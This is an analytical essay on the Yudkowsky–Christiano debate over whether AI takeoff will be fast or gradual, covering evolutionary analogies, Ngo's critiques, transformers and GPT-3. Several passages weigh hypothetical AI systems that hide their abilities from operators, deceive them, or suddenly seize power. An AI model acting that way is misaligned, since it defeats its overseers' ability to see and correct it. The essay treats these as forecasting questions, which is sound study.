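Yudkowsky could cite the table's third column in support of his view. The weakest AI looks almost as good as the strongest at a single step, but the strongest is about sixty times as likely to finish a long task. Someone who had seen only the AI with 95% reliability per step would have concluded that AI couldn't do such tasks, and would have been wrong once reliability rose by four percentage points.

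Christiano could use the other two. The AI at 95% is already useful for short jobs. With someone checking its work, it can also do the long ones, for about one and a half times the effort the AI at 99% needs. Customers would pay for it, and developers would have a reason to improve it through 96%, 97% and 98%. By the time an AI could do the long task alone, people would have been using its predecessors on that task for a while.

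Checking matters because it allows mistakes to be corrected, but it is possible only for some aims. A programmer can rerun code and a factory can scrap a bad part, but an AI trying to deceive its operators cannot ask them to catch its mistakes and let it try again. So the sudden change Yudkowsky described is most plausible for takeovers and surprise attacks, and least plausible for most of the work that makes up world output.

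Both men could then be partly right. AI might earn more and more money for years in jobs where people can correct it, and still become able to seize power quite suddenly. That would pass Christiano's test for slow takeoff, but the gradual takeoff would give less warning of the danger than of the economic boom. Yudkowsky would not accept that AI's earnings would grow this way, mainly because he thought regulation would keep useful AI out of most of the economy.

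The argument about hiding also depends on everyone hiding. A single cautious AI, or one secretive company, can keep its best abilities from showing up on the graphs. But if ten companies have systems of about the same strength, any one of them can gain by selling what the others are holding back. An AI that is hiding its abilities must also do its ordinary work convincingly, or its operators will replace it, and that work would show up in output.

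### Earlier systems that could do practically the same thing

Late in the chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to agree on what Christiano's view ruled out. Yudkowsky said that, on his own view, a world-ending prototype could appear without any earlier prototype having both contained 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars. He suggested that Christiano's view was largely about ruling this out.

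Christiano answered that he had no strong opinion about shares of technology. His main claim was that earlier systems "could do practically the same thing" as the final one. If the final system could foom in a day, a system built years earlier could have foomed in a month, and it would have done so first.

This is a better argument than the one Yudkowsky had been attacking. It compares what two systems can do rather than their parts, so the many machines that had most of the right parts and didn't work are no longer an objection. It also deals with some of the thresholds, because a slower foom would still count as a foom, and an AI that could overpower everyone in a month has no reason to wait for a successor that could do it in a day, unless people would notice and stop it within that month.

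Christiano's argument isn't comforting, because if he is right, the dangerous system is weaker than the one people have been imagining and arrives years earlier.

The restated premise is also a stronger claim than the original. Almost any invention has a predecessor with most of its parts, so the old premise was easy to defend. The new premise is that the predecessor performed nearly as well, and Christiano has to show that for AI in particular. The Chicago pile is a counterexample, because no earlier pile had sustained a chain reaction slowly. Yudkowsky suggested that the world-ending system might likewise be the first to pass some critical point, such as thinking in a truly general way or improving itself without stalling. Christiano called these models of AI progress "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them.

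Christiano also argued that if powerful prototypes can go straight from doing nothing to doing something that matters, there should be examples of it before the end of the world. Yudkowsky offered the example of an electrical device that starts working when you plug it in, but immediately withdrew it as a "facile bad analogy". He preferred the example of an AI system that fails until its builders are told about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train.

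Christiano agreed that individual projects often improve suddenly. He denied that the best systems in a field do, because their builders have already made the easy improvements. A student's program may go from useless to excellent in an afternoon because the student has learned something that every leading laboratory already knew. The state of the art could jump like that only if all the laboratories had been missing something just as important.

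### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky objected that the essay's structure settled the argument in advance, and he called the essay "one very long filibuster". He said it takes gradual change as the default without showing the smooth cases that would justify this, so readers cannot ask whether AI resembles them. He suspected that everyone was vaguely thinking of a mature manufacturing industry, where many competitors each add small improvements.

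Christiano thought the fast view needed positive evidence. In a later discussion, he explained more plainly than in the essay why he expected gradual progress by default. He said that many people will work on something if it is obviously very valuable, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. He thought nobody had said much about why AI should be an exception, whereas there were "fantastic arguments" for treating nuclear weapons as one.

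This answers part of the complaint. A default based on past cases is a legitimate starting point, and exceptions don't refute it. Christiano claimed only that a slightly worse AI will "probably" come first and that his rule holds for most things. Yudkowsky's examples show that the inference can fail, which Christiano had already acknowledged when he named nuclear weapons. To justify moving far from the default, Yudkowsky would have to show that the inference often fails, or that AI is like the cases where it does.

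Yudkowsky's examples can't show that the argument fails often, because he chose them. People remember the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb partly because those were dramatic, and tend to forget small improvements, such as ships getting 2% bigger in a year. The next day, Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he wrote that the tendency of breakthroughs to come from outside the popular line of research might be just "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases".

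Christiano's case is weakest in the closing passage on the weight of evidence, where he dismisses all nine arguments for fast takeoff because he finds them consistent with continuous change. Evidence can be consistent with a view and still count against it. A wet pavement is consistent with a dry night, since someone may have washed the street, but it makes rain more likely.

Small pieces of evidence like this can also add up. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, then learns of nine independent considerations, each 1.3 times as likely to hold if the fast view is true as if it is false. Each is weak evidence alone, but together they multiply the odds by about 10.6 and raise the chance to 54%.

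Christiano could reply with good reason that the nine arguments are not independent, though he doesn't do so in that passage. He says that the argument about universality thresholds leads almost straight back to the one about a missing insight, and the argument about sudden understanding is close to both. If the nine amount to only three separate considerations of the same strength, the chance rises from 10% to about 20%. Any argument he answers completely should not change the odds at all. The essay's conclusion may therefore be about right, but that depends on how good the nine answers are, and showing consistency with continuous change is not enough.

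Yudkowsky imagines an essay that takes fast takeoff as the default, which is a useful check on the method. Its writer could say that the smooth growth of world output is consistent with fast takeoff, since output would stay on trend until the end. The steady improvement of chess programs is consistent with it too, because chess programs are not general. The writer would then conclude that no argument for slow takeoff had undermined the default. An argument that works equally well for either side can't settle which is right, so the choice depends on the evidence for each default.

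Yudkowsky also argued that slow takeoff was a more elaborate story than fast takeoff. It requires, he said, an AI general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to improve itself or end the world. Companies have to adopt it almost everywhere, and nobody can build anything much better for four years. He wrote a dialogue in which he asks Simplicio, a character who believes this story, exactly what kind of AI it would be. Simplicio couldn't say, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano couldn't either.

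The demand for a concrete picture was reasonable. "Takeoff speeds" doesn't supply one, but Christiano did when he joined the chat. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on until they were speeding up programming a great deal, all well before the end. His view requires only a series of systems, each a little more capable than the last, not one AI that stays at the same level for four years. The fast view, in turn, requires every system before the last one to fail to change the economy much, either because it is too weak or because nobody is allowed to use it. Counting the conditions for each view doesn't show which view is less likely.

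Alexander compares this part of the debate to tennis, with each side answering the other's comparisons with its own favourites. Christiano's were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, computers and ships, while Yudkowsky's included the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and the atomic bomb. Alexander thought both tried hard to avoid arguing this way, but neither entirely succeeded. Yudkowsky had concluded as early as 2013 that the available comparisons contradict one another and that one has to look at how intelligence itself works. But when Christiano asked in "Takeoff speeds" for historical examples that show why AI would jump, Yudkowsky listed humans and chimpanzees first, and again a few lines later.

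## What humans and chimpanzees show about sudden gains

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and their genes are still very similar. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts. Yet humans can build nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees' tools include sticks for catching termites. No ape drives a car, even with ten times as many accidents as a person, and none has got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology in a human brain but less than 10% of the effect on the world.

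If AI is like this, a developer could take a system at the chimpanzee's level, of little use to anyone, and give it human abilities with one modest change. Evolution took millions of years to triple the size of a brain, but a company can triple the computing power behind an AI in about a year. The economy would get no warning from slightly weaker systems. Humans did have a slightly weaker predecessor in *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky called "a slightly worse human". It lived for well over a million years and left behind stone tools and traces of fire.

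### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless "because they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution had favored animals that were good at surviving and breeding in forests, which hardly depends on a talent for technology or science. So there might well be simple changes that would make a chimpanzee much better at both but that evolution had not favored.

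He added that selection can change direction quickly. When an animal's way of life changes, a skill that had not affected its survival can start to matter a great deal. Evolution also doesn't favor traits because they will help an animal's distant descendants. And it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though a group that does so may come to dominate the planet.

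Features nobody is working on also change suddenly in human technology. A company that cares only about its cars' speed may double their noise from one model to the next. But AI developers want useful systems and check how useful each one is, so Christiano expected them to make the easy improvements as they went along, and usefulness to rise steadily as a result.

Yudkowsky had come across a similar answer in 2018 in the AI Impacts article on sudden progress. In his brief remarks on it, he wrote that he didn't see how the claim that evolution wasn't selecting for science answered "Gosh hominids sure got better at that quickly." He could imagine one detailed argument behind it, but he wasn't sure AI Impacts meant that one.

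### How much the example can change a belief

Christiano also wrote that the prior probability of his explanation sets an upper limit on how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the example of humans. Let J be the hypothesis that intelligence jumps by nature, even when designers aim for usefulness throughout. Let D be the observation that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short time. Let S be Christiano's alternative explanation, and let P(S) be the probability someone would have given S before looking at the evidence, assuming that J is false.

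The observation favours J by the ratio of two probabilities, how likely D is if J is true and how likely it is if J is false. The first can't be more than 1. The second can't be less than P(S), because whenever S is true it produces D. So:

P(D | J) / P(D | not J) ≤ 1 / P(S)

If P(S) is 0.25, the observation can multiply the odds on J by at most 4. The table shows the effect for someone who initially gave J a 10% chance.

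| P(S) | Largest possible factor | Highest chance of J afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 69% |

The real change should usually be smaller than these figures, since J might not have produced humans so quickly, and other explanations that don't involve J might have. But the limit is higher if S produces D only some of the time. If P(S) is 0.25 and S produces a human-like leap half the time, the largest factor is 8, which would raise the probability of J from 10% to 47%.

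The formula is correct, but it helps Christiano only if P(S) is fairly high, and he didn't give a value for it. Yudkowsky thought P(S) was low. In his view, theories that explain away the few awkward facts available often don't deserve much prior probability, and people who base their picture of the future on them drift into "private fantasy worlds".

How fair this is depends on which part of S he means. Nobody disputes that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build power stations. But S also has to include the claim that an ape's brain could easily have been made much better, and that steady selection for usefulness would have produced those improvements gradually. That claim is much less certain, and most of the later argument is about it.

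### What a few genes made possible

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a few genes gave humans very wide abilities, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. To build the first nuclear plant, a species must master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that its ancestors never dealt with. Evolution selected humans for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also master these subjects. People also had to invent new ways of thinking, but these needed no new genes, so they could spread far faster than evolution works.

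Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it had to build on genes that had helped apes live as apes. Yudkowsky argued that if humans gained abilities in so many new fields at once, some small change to a brain must be enough to produce those abilities. That is a fact about which minds are possible, so it also holds when a company is the designer.

Christiano had also said that simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at science. So both men believed that a small change to a mind can make it far more capable, but they disagreed about when AI developers would find one. Christiano expected them to find it early, while their systems were still so weak that even a large improvement would not greatly affect the world. Yudkowsky thought they could easily find it late, when they already had enormous computing power to use on it.

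The human example can't settle this, because it shows that such a step exists but not what comes before it on a different route. Yudkowsky granted part of the point, agreeing that general ability should develop at least somewhat differently when people are aiming for it, and that AI was already taking another path. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small corrections, picks up shallow patterns far faster than evolution lays down genes. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero were both less intelligent than a chimpanzee, though GPT-3 could beat one at many text tasks and MuZero at many video games.

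Yudkowsky still saw no reason to expect this shallower kind of AI to double the world economy before someone found the deeper kind. He said Christiano was "asking for a specific miracle". But the history of apes is poor evidence that the deeper kind would come first, because ape evolution involved no customers who would pay for slightly better engineering ability and no investors looking for ways to improve it.

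A reader pressed Christiano on this difference in the comments under the transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano published. Christiano had said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion on a technology and suddenly make $100 billion a year from it. The reader asked whether that was a good description of what happened with early humans. Christiano replied that it didn't describe them at all, because "no one spent any money on R&D". The reader thought research spending just uses resources to explore a promising set of designs, as natural selection does.

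Christiano accepted that evolution and research have a lot in common. But he said there were many ways to draw the comparison, and that evolution lacks some important features of research, above all people who think ahead. That difference matters because his forecast depends on investors who foresee a valuable goal and pay for imperfect versions of it, while natural selection can explore designs without such foresight.

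### Ngo's two questions

Ngo made the most careful criticism of Christiano's answer in 2020, a year before the commentary. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he called it the "changing selection pressures argument" and complained that such an influential argument had received very little scrutiny. He focused on culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, because science and technology depend on it and its early forms are easier to recognise.

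Ngo thought Christiano's argument required that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers would keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems. He gave the first claim a 50% chance and the second 30%, and warned that both numbers were very rough.

He started by observing that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but almost nothing like language or teaching. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have not developed a simple language. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

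| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't much use until a species is close to humans in other ways | 40% | Yudkowsky |
| It would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly | 45% | Christiano |
| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% | Yudkowsky |

Culture might be of little use at first because it depends on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill will survive about ten attempts on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it survives about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful. Ngo drew on experiments by Lewis and Laland for this argument, and added Dunbar's idea that human brains grew to cope with larger social groups, in which culture may also be more useful.

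A commenter pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others, just as catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Skills might therefore become teachable one after another, and culture as a whole could grow smoothly even if each skill spread suddenly. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive. He thought accurate copying would matter more where one skill depends on another, as in most technology.

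The explanation that supports Christiano's view is that culture requires at least two individuals. An animal that starts to speak gains nothing if no other animal understands it, and listeners risk being deceived. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives, and Ngo found it odd that early forms of culture had not evolved the same way if they were so useful. He still gave this explanation the highest estimate of the three, because he could imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

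If culture was too complex for other animals, humans may have needed strong general abilities before they could acquire it. Similarly, AI developers might work towards usefulness the whole time and still see an important skill improve very quickly once their systems had the abilities it depends on.

### Whether developers would miss something too

Ngo was more doubtful about the people building AI. Evolution may have overlooked something simple for a long time, but scientists do that too. After Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Ngo suspected that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

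AI Impacts had found that large jumps are rare in other technologies, even though researchers in those fields must have missed ideas too. Ngo thought AI might be different because people don't design most of a modern AI system. They choose a general plan, and training works out the details. Researchers don't understand these details well, which makes it easier for them to miss an important idea.

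Some ideas add more if they are discovered later, when systems have more computing power. Suppose an idea triples what a system gets out of its computing power. If someone finds it when the system has 100 units, it adds the equivalent of 200, but at 10,000 units it adds the equivalent of 20,000. An idea that only saves a fixed amount of computing power matters less as computers get cheaper. Ngo was very uncertain which kind is more common, but his best guess was that AI was moving towards ideas that multiply the value of computing power.

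Ngo still worried that developers who want useful AI might train for something else. Useful work is hard to measure, so they may reward tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. Training would then select for one thing and produce another, much as evolution did. Christiano had said that this often happens within a single training run but not across machine learning as a whole. Ngo thought that might be true so far, but he expected the problem to get worse as AI systems became more general, for much the same reasons that many people expect AI to become harder to control.

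Ngo also gave a reason why Christiano might be right about the economy even if developers do miss important ideas. An animal dies if it isn't competent at everything its life requires, but an AI that can do only part of a job is still valuable because people can do the rest.

A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* multiplied Ngo's two estimates and got a 15% chance that both claims were true, which seemed to leave an 85% chance that Yudkowsky's argument was right. Ngo said he had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because each further level of detail made him less confident that he was still arguing about the right thing. The 15% figure is also unreliable because multiplying the estimates treats the claims as independent, and Ngo thought they were closely connected. If Christiano's answer fails, the example of humans is again evidence for a sudden takeoff, but not proof.

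### Breeding monkeys for civilisation

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments. He thought Ngo was wrong to describe evolution as having overlooked culture, because evolution had never been selecting for culture. He compared this to a case in which he studies physics for years, then learns abstract algebra unusually fast when he needs it for a research problem. Anyone who tested only his algebra would see a sudden leap, because he hadn't studied algebra before.

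Shah therefore thought it made little difference whether developers were cleverer than evolution. Even if they had no more foresight than evolution, he would expect steady progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. Ngo replied that culture is eventually very good for survival, so one could equally well describe evolution as optimizing for survival and doing it badly. Shah accepted this as a possible description but didn't think it helped to predict anything.

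Ngo and Shah disagreed about a thought experiment of Ngo's, in which breeders always choose the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more gradually than humans did, provided that the breeders could also select for early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would look much like ours.

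The experiment would take far too long to run, but it is more relevant than the comparison with chimpanzees. AI developers can also largely meet Shah's condition, since they test weak systems on small tasks and keep the changes that help. But they can't be sure that doing well on small tasks leads towards the abilities they eventually want.

By September 2021 Ngo had a version of Christiano's argument that he found more convincing. He says in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for these abilities because they had no accumulated culture in which to use them. Intelligence helps an animal develop technology far more when the animal can build on what others have worked out. AI systems learn from human language and culture from the beginning, so later systems can't make a large gain by acquiring them for the first time. Ngo thought Christiano might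 have meant this all along, though he didn't remember finding it in Christiano's earlier writing.

Pope takes this further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in how widely an AI's abilities apply. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* compares this to a training process that lets a system learn for billions of steps, deletes it, makes one small adjustment and starts again from nothing. Once each learner can build on the last one's progress, ability will rise sharply, even if no individual learns much better than before. Developers don't train AI this way, so they have no such waste to eliminate.

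This weakens the comparison considerably if culture was the main cause of the human leap. The comparison still holds in part, because something about human brains had to change before culture could accumulate. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from one another, but they have not built up anything like human knowledge.

### Cheetahs, elephants and a pile of G

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the subject again on 4 November 2021, in a conversation they published in February 2022. Yudkowsky said that, on the surface at least, human evolution looked much more like his account than Christiano's, as though one company had won the whole race with no competitors. Christiano agreed that the extent of the victory fitted Yudkowsky's view better. But he described humans' competitors as "tens of millions of years behind" rather than nonexistent, which he considered a reasonable lead in a contest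 as slow as evolution.

Yudkowsky thought that brains can produce something he called G, and that a creature needs a great deal of it before it can outdo specialised rivals. Even a thousand years ago, cheetahs were faster than any human. An investor who wanted faster animals would have paid to improve cheetahs, perhaps by borrowing from falcons. The investor would have seen nothing worth copying in humans until very late, and by the time people could build cars, they had already taken over the planet.

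Yudkowsky thought that, in the same way, companies might invest in profitable specialised robots and neglect the kind of AI that leads to general intelligence, because early versions of it would make poor robots. If AI followed human history exactly, it would become able to build better robots about an hour before it could take over the world. He said this was not his median estimate, but pointed out that history had gone that way.

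Christiano followed the comparison up to this point but said it left out what mattered most to him. A half-developed AI doesn't have to be a good robot to be valuable, because it can help people design robots or AI. An early human couldn't help natural selection design a better human. Christiano expected AI to be valuable in research for years before it could take over, and to attract huge investment as a result.

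Christiano also doubted that G was useless in small amounts. He thought human brains were better than other animals' at nearly everything, including moving a body. He expected that an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat an ordinary elephant in a fight without using tools. Yudkowsky called this "a strange viewpoint" and wondered whether their disagreement depended on it. If Christiano is right, a general AI should do well at ordinary jobs early on, and investors will notice. Neither had evidence about elephants, and Christiano said he knew little about the subject and might change his mind.

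One commenter objected that people had spent fortunes trying to make something like a better cheetah, by breeding faster horses. The fastest racing horses now reach about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's speed. But cars and aeroplanes became far faster than horses, so anyone who had forecast the future of transport from progress in horse breeding would have been badly wrong. Christiano agreed that new methods often overtake old ones. He didn't think this hurt his case, because a new method usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and in an important field people begin investing in it before it overtakes the old one. He gave early cars as an example.

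The next day Yudkowsky summed up his view that general intelligence starts working once enough pieces are in place, like a machine that has just received its last gear. He rejected the comparison to a dial that makes everything happen 50% faster when turned up by 50%. He added that things might move slowly at first, with people still pushing the AI along, before its progress began to build on itself.

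Human history included a long wait of this kind. People with brains much like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only about the last 12,000. The wait was short by evolutionary standards, though very long compared with a human lifetime. If AI goes through a similar period, its effect on the economy will depend on how long the wait lasts and how much useful work the AI can do in the meantime.

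## Whether general intelligence depends on one decisive insight

If general intelligence starts working only when the last piece is in place, whoever finds that piece could go from a weak system to an overwhelmingly powerful one very quickly. Three of the nine arguments in "Takeoff speeds" are versions of this idea. One is that AGI needs an insight nobody has had yet, which the essay calls the "secret sauce". Another is that a system crosses a threshold beyond which it can teach itself anything, and the third is that understanding of the world arrives all at once.

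### The secret sauce

Christiano answered that few inventions in history had depended on one decisive insight, and he saw no reason to think AGI was more likely to than other technologies. He thought the closest comparisons were earlier uses of AI, which had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed for their best historical examples.

One reader suggested matrix multiplication as an example, saying that a few insights had cut the time for one calculation from a decade to a second. Matrix multiplication combines large tables of numbers and takes up most of the computing in a neural network. Christiano replied that Strassen's method, a shortcut from 1969, was slower than the textbook method on every matrix that computers of the 1970s could handle, and that its gains were still small decades later.

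Another reader thought AI researchers might be using methods that need far more computation than necessary as problems get larger. A better method would then bring a sudden gain, especially if the hardware already existed. Christiano knew of no economically important case where such an improvement had made solving typical problems a hundred times faster. He said even one case would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff, and he would change his view a lot if such cases were common.

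The reader tentatively offered the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. For *n* samples, it takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps instead of the roughly *n*² that the obvious method takes. That is about 100 times fewer steps for 1,024 samples and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Cooley and Tukey published the method in 1965, and digital audio, radio and medical scanners now depend on it. It comes close to what Christiano asked for, but its economic effects took decades because they depended on computers becoming cheap.

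### AlphaFold 2 and transformers

AlphaFold 2 was one of two recent AI examples on Yudkowsky's list. Made by Google's DeepMind laboratory, it predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. At the field's contest in 2018, the first AlphaFold scored about 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Yudkowsky wrote that it shocked researchers who had already been shocked by the first version. He didn't attribute the improvement to one new idea. Most of the pieces had precedents in the field, he wrote, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded because "Deepmind alone actually knows how to combine that stuff".

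In his published chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was pretty small. He would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it cost, though not by a return of ten times the cost in a case picked because it worked well.

His guess about AlphaFold 2's value looks too low. It became a standard tool in biology, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But about eight months after the 2020 contest, a university team led by David Baker released a program that was nearly as accurate, having seen only an outline of DeepMind's method. AlphaFold 2 was also useful for only one kind of problem, so it is a better example of a sudden advance than of an insight that opens up many fields at once.

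Transformers are a stronger candidate for a decisive insight. Google researchers introduced this neural network design in 2017, and GPT-3 and its successors use it. Yudkowsky supposes that there is a "real core of generality", a mechanism of thought that works across nearly all domains. Christiano had asked whether graphs of a model's error against its size would look distinctive when a system reached that core. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the graphs jumped when researchers added transformers.

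Christiano said transformers helped significantly, but not hugely compared with simply making models bigger, though he had only one good graph in mind. He added that transformers had arrived before researchers began testing models on the tasks where they helped most. Yudkowsky said the technology that ended the world might likewise bring no big gain at first on the tasks people were already measuring, and then improve much faster on tasks that few people had cared about.

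Later measurements suggest that transformers behaved somewhat like this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to see how much each contributed. These explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature explained less than a further tenfold gain.

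They then compared transformers with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the models used more computing power. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch to transformers. The figure depends heavily on extrapolating from fairly small experiments, but it suggests that one innovation mattered more than all the others together.

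An advantage that grows with scale is easy to miss in small experiments. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in those experiments, and its advantage doubles each time developers use ten times as much computing power. At a million times the original scale, it will be 128 times as efficient as the old one.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that a single idea can matter enormously, but the gain here was gradual. The larger model in the original transformer paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The rest of the gain came over several years, as companies spent more. The data centres now exist, so if someone found an equally important idea today, the whole gain could arrive with the next large training run. Developers can at least notice such an idea early by testing new designs at several sizes and seeing whether the advantage grows.

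Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week later, in a conversation they published with Cotra. Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether AGI would be like an innovation or like the performance of a whole industry. Christiano agreed, and said that innovations usually start small and become more like industries as they grow. He thought deep learning was already at that stage. He said early prototypes such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had changed people's views very quickly, but newer ideas were increasingly worth no more than a modest increase in model size, and big surprises were rarer.

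The small gains that Gundlach's team measured for most innovations fit this description. They don't show that the big surprises are over, since the transformer was four years old when Christiano said this and most of its advantage had not yet appeared.

### Buying universality early

Christiano calls a system universal if it could keep learning to arbitrarily high ability given enough time. It is easy to imagine a weak AI as a person with a handicap that slowly shrinks. In that picture, the AI becomes universal when the handicap disappears, with all its other abilities already in place, and takes off.

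Christiano thought that if universality was very useful, designers would accept a slower or more expensive system to get it sooner, so the first universal systems would be weak in other ways. The threshold would then matter only if no design could cross it, however slow or expensive, until someone found the missing insight, which is the secret sauce argument again.

Christiano also believed that developers could already have built universal AIs in 2018. He wrote that they hadn't bothered because universality wasn't important to performance and the systems would have been really slow. He said the argument for this was too complicated for the essay and that his case did not rest on it. Yudkowsky couldn't tell why Christiano made this claim. His best guess was that Christiano thought the case for fast takeoff required universality to come late and suddenly.

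The reading group that discussed the essay in 2018 raised a more basic problem. Designers can trade speed for universality only if they know how to make a universal system. The group thought most AI researchers would say that nobody knew how.

Yudkowsky was less sceptical on this point. He called it "very plausibly true" that universality would come early, in systems weaker than humans, and he expected AGI long before anyone tried to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee's brain. He objected to what Christiano concluded from early universality.

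Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's section argues only that the first universal system will be weak, and doesn't address how quickly it would improve. Suppose such a system produces an exciting result, and its developers give it a hundred times as much computing power. For a slow takeoff, the system must produce something useful enough within about a year to start doubling the world economy, yet take at least five years to produce anything that could end the world.

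"Weak" could also be misleading, because a system worse than a chimpanzee at general thought could still be very powerful. When our ancestors began to think generally, they could not write computer programs or do exact arithmetic. An AI at the same stage might do both, think much faster, and have access to its own code and memory. If someone told it the rules of Go, it might play better than any human after a day of practice.

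This objection leaves a large gap in Christiano's argument, but the gap isn't evidence for a fast or a slow takeoff. The same head start in programming and arithmetic would make the AI both more useful to customers and better at improving itself. Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out that a shallow system short of universality would have huge effects, though the essay hadn't argued for this and he doubted that regulators would allow it.

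The history of language models supports Christiano's claim that designers will pay for generality. A language model is a slow and expensive way to add two numbers or sort an email, and for years specialised programs did many such jobs better. Companies built language models anyway because one system could do many different things. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using them. It is less clear whether they were universal, because the models of that time stopped learning from experience once training ended, except through notes they could carry from one conversation to the next.

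### Whether understanding arrives all at once

Christiano next considered the argument that understanding might "click", taking a system from not understanding much to understanding basically everything. The proposed reason was that everything in the world is connected with everything else. He replied that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it.

A LessWrong user later offered a version of it in which many copies of a twelve-year-old's mind are given a thousand years and the whole internet to produce useful research. The user thought they would probably fail, while copies of the same person at nineteen might succeed because they would be mature enough to divide the work sensibly and notice when their approach wasn't working. A small improvement in judgement between those ages might make an enormous difference.

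The user presented this as speculation, and it may exaggerate how suddenly AI would improve. Developers would not leave a system alone for a thousand years. They could correct its mistakes long before it could notice them itself, as teachers do with children.

Yudkowsky said the essay had misdescribed the idea. He repeated his point about handaxes, that a core of thought shaped by a few skills can work for many others. He thought the shallow patterns that the AI of 2021 had learned added up only to a "weird pseudo-intelligence" that did not reach far beyond its training data. He said people could imagine a kind of AI between this and human thought but had never seen one, and he warned against confusing imagination with knowledge.

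Yudkowsky's warning also applies to his own view. Nobody had seen a machine with the deeper core either, and his main reason for expecting one was that humans have it.

Soares had argued for sudden gains differently in MIRI's brief 2018 response. Different groups build AI in different ways, and each system improves along its own curve, so he thought it was a mistake to look for jumps in the learning of a single system. Some curves are very steep when the system first begins to work, as when Google's search engine went from not working to working a little. A new system might therefore surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after its builders finished it.

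His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi. DeepMind had redesigned an earlier program rather than just training it more, and the new one learned much faster, though nobody claimed that its learning curve contained a jump. Soares thought the main disagreement was about whether progress would come from existing systems moving along their learning curves or from new systems with steeper ones.

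Grace answered that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean something like one system being much better than the one before, so a steep learning curve matters only if it puts the new system far ahead of the best existing one.

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became the best player in the world after about four hours of training, when it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. But the best standard of play rose only modestly, because Stockfish was already so good. In their hundred-game match in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, under conditions that some chess programmers thought unfair to Stockfish. That result corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, which measures players' strength, and many strong human players are further apart than that.

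Soares's argument is therefore most worrying in fields where existing AI systems are poor. If AI is already doing much of the world's research when a faster learner appears, that learner has a high standard to beat. But if no other AI can do research, the same learning curve would look like a jump to everyone outside the laboratory.

### Gwern and Barnett on GPT-3

GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It had more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. It is therefore a poor example of a decisive insight and a better test of whether understanding appears suddenly as a system grows. Yudkowsky thought many abilities had seemed to appear at once between the two models.

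Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions about AI, commented on the debate that Yudkowsky and Christiano published. He posted a graph of how well language models had predicted words in a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, which Barnett didn't find very impressive. He suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing, then withdrew the word "marketing".

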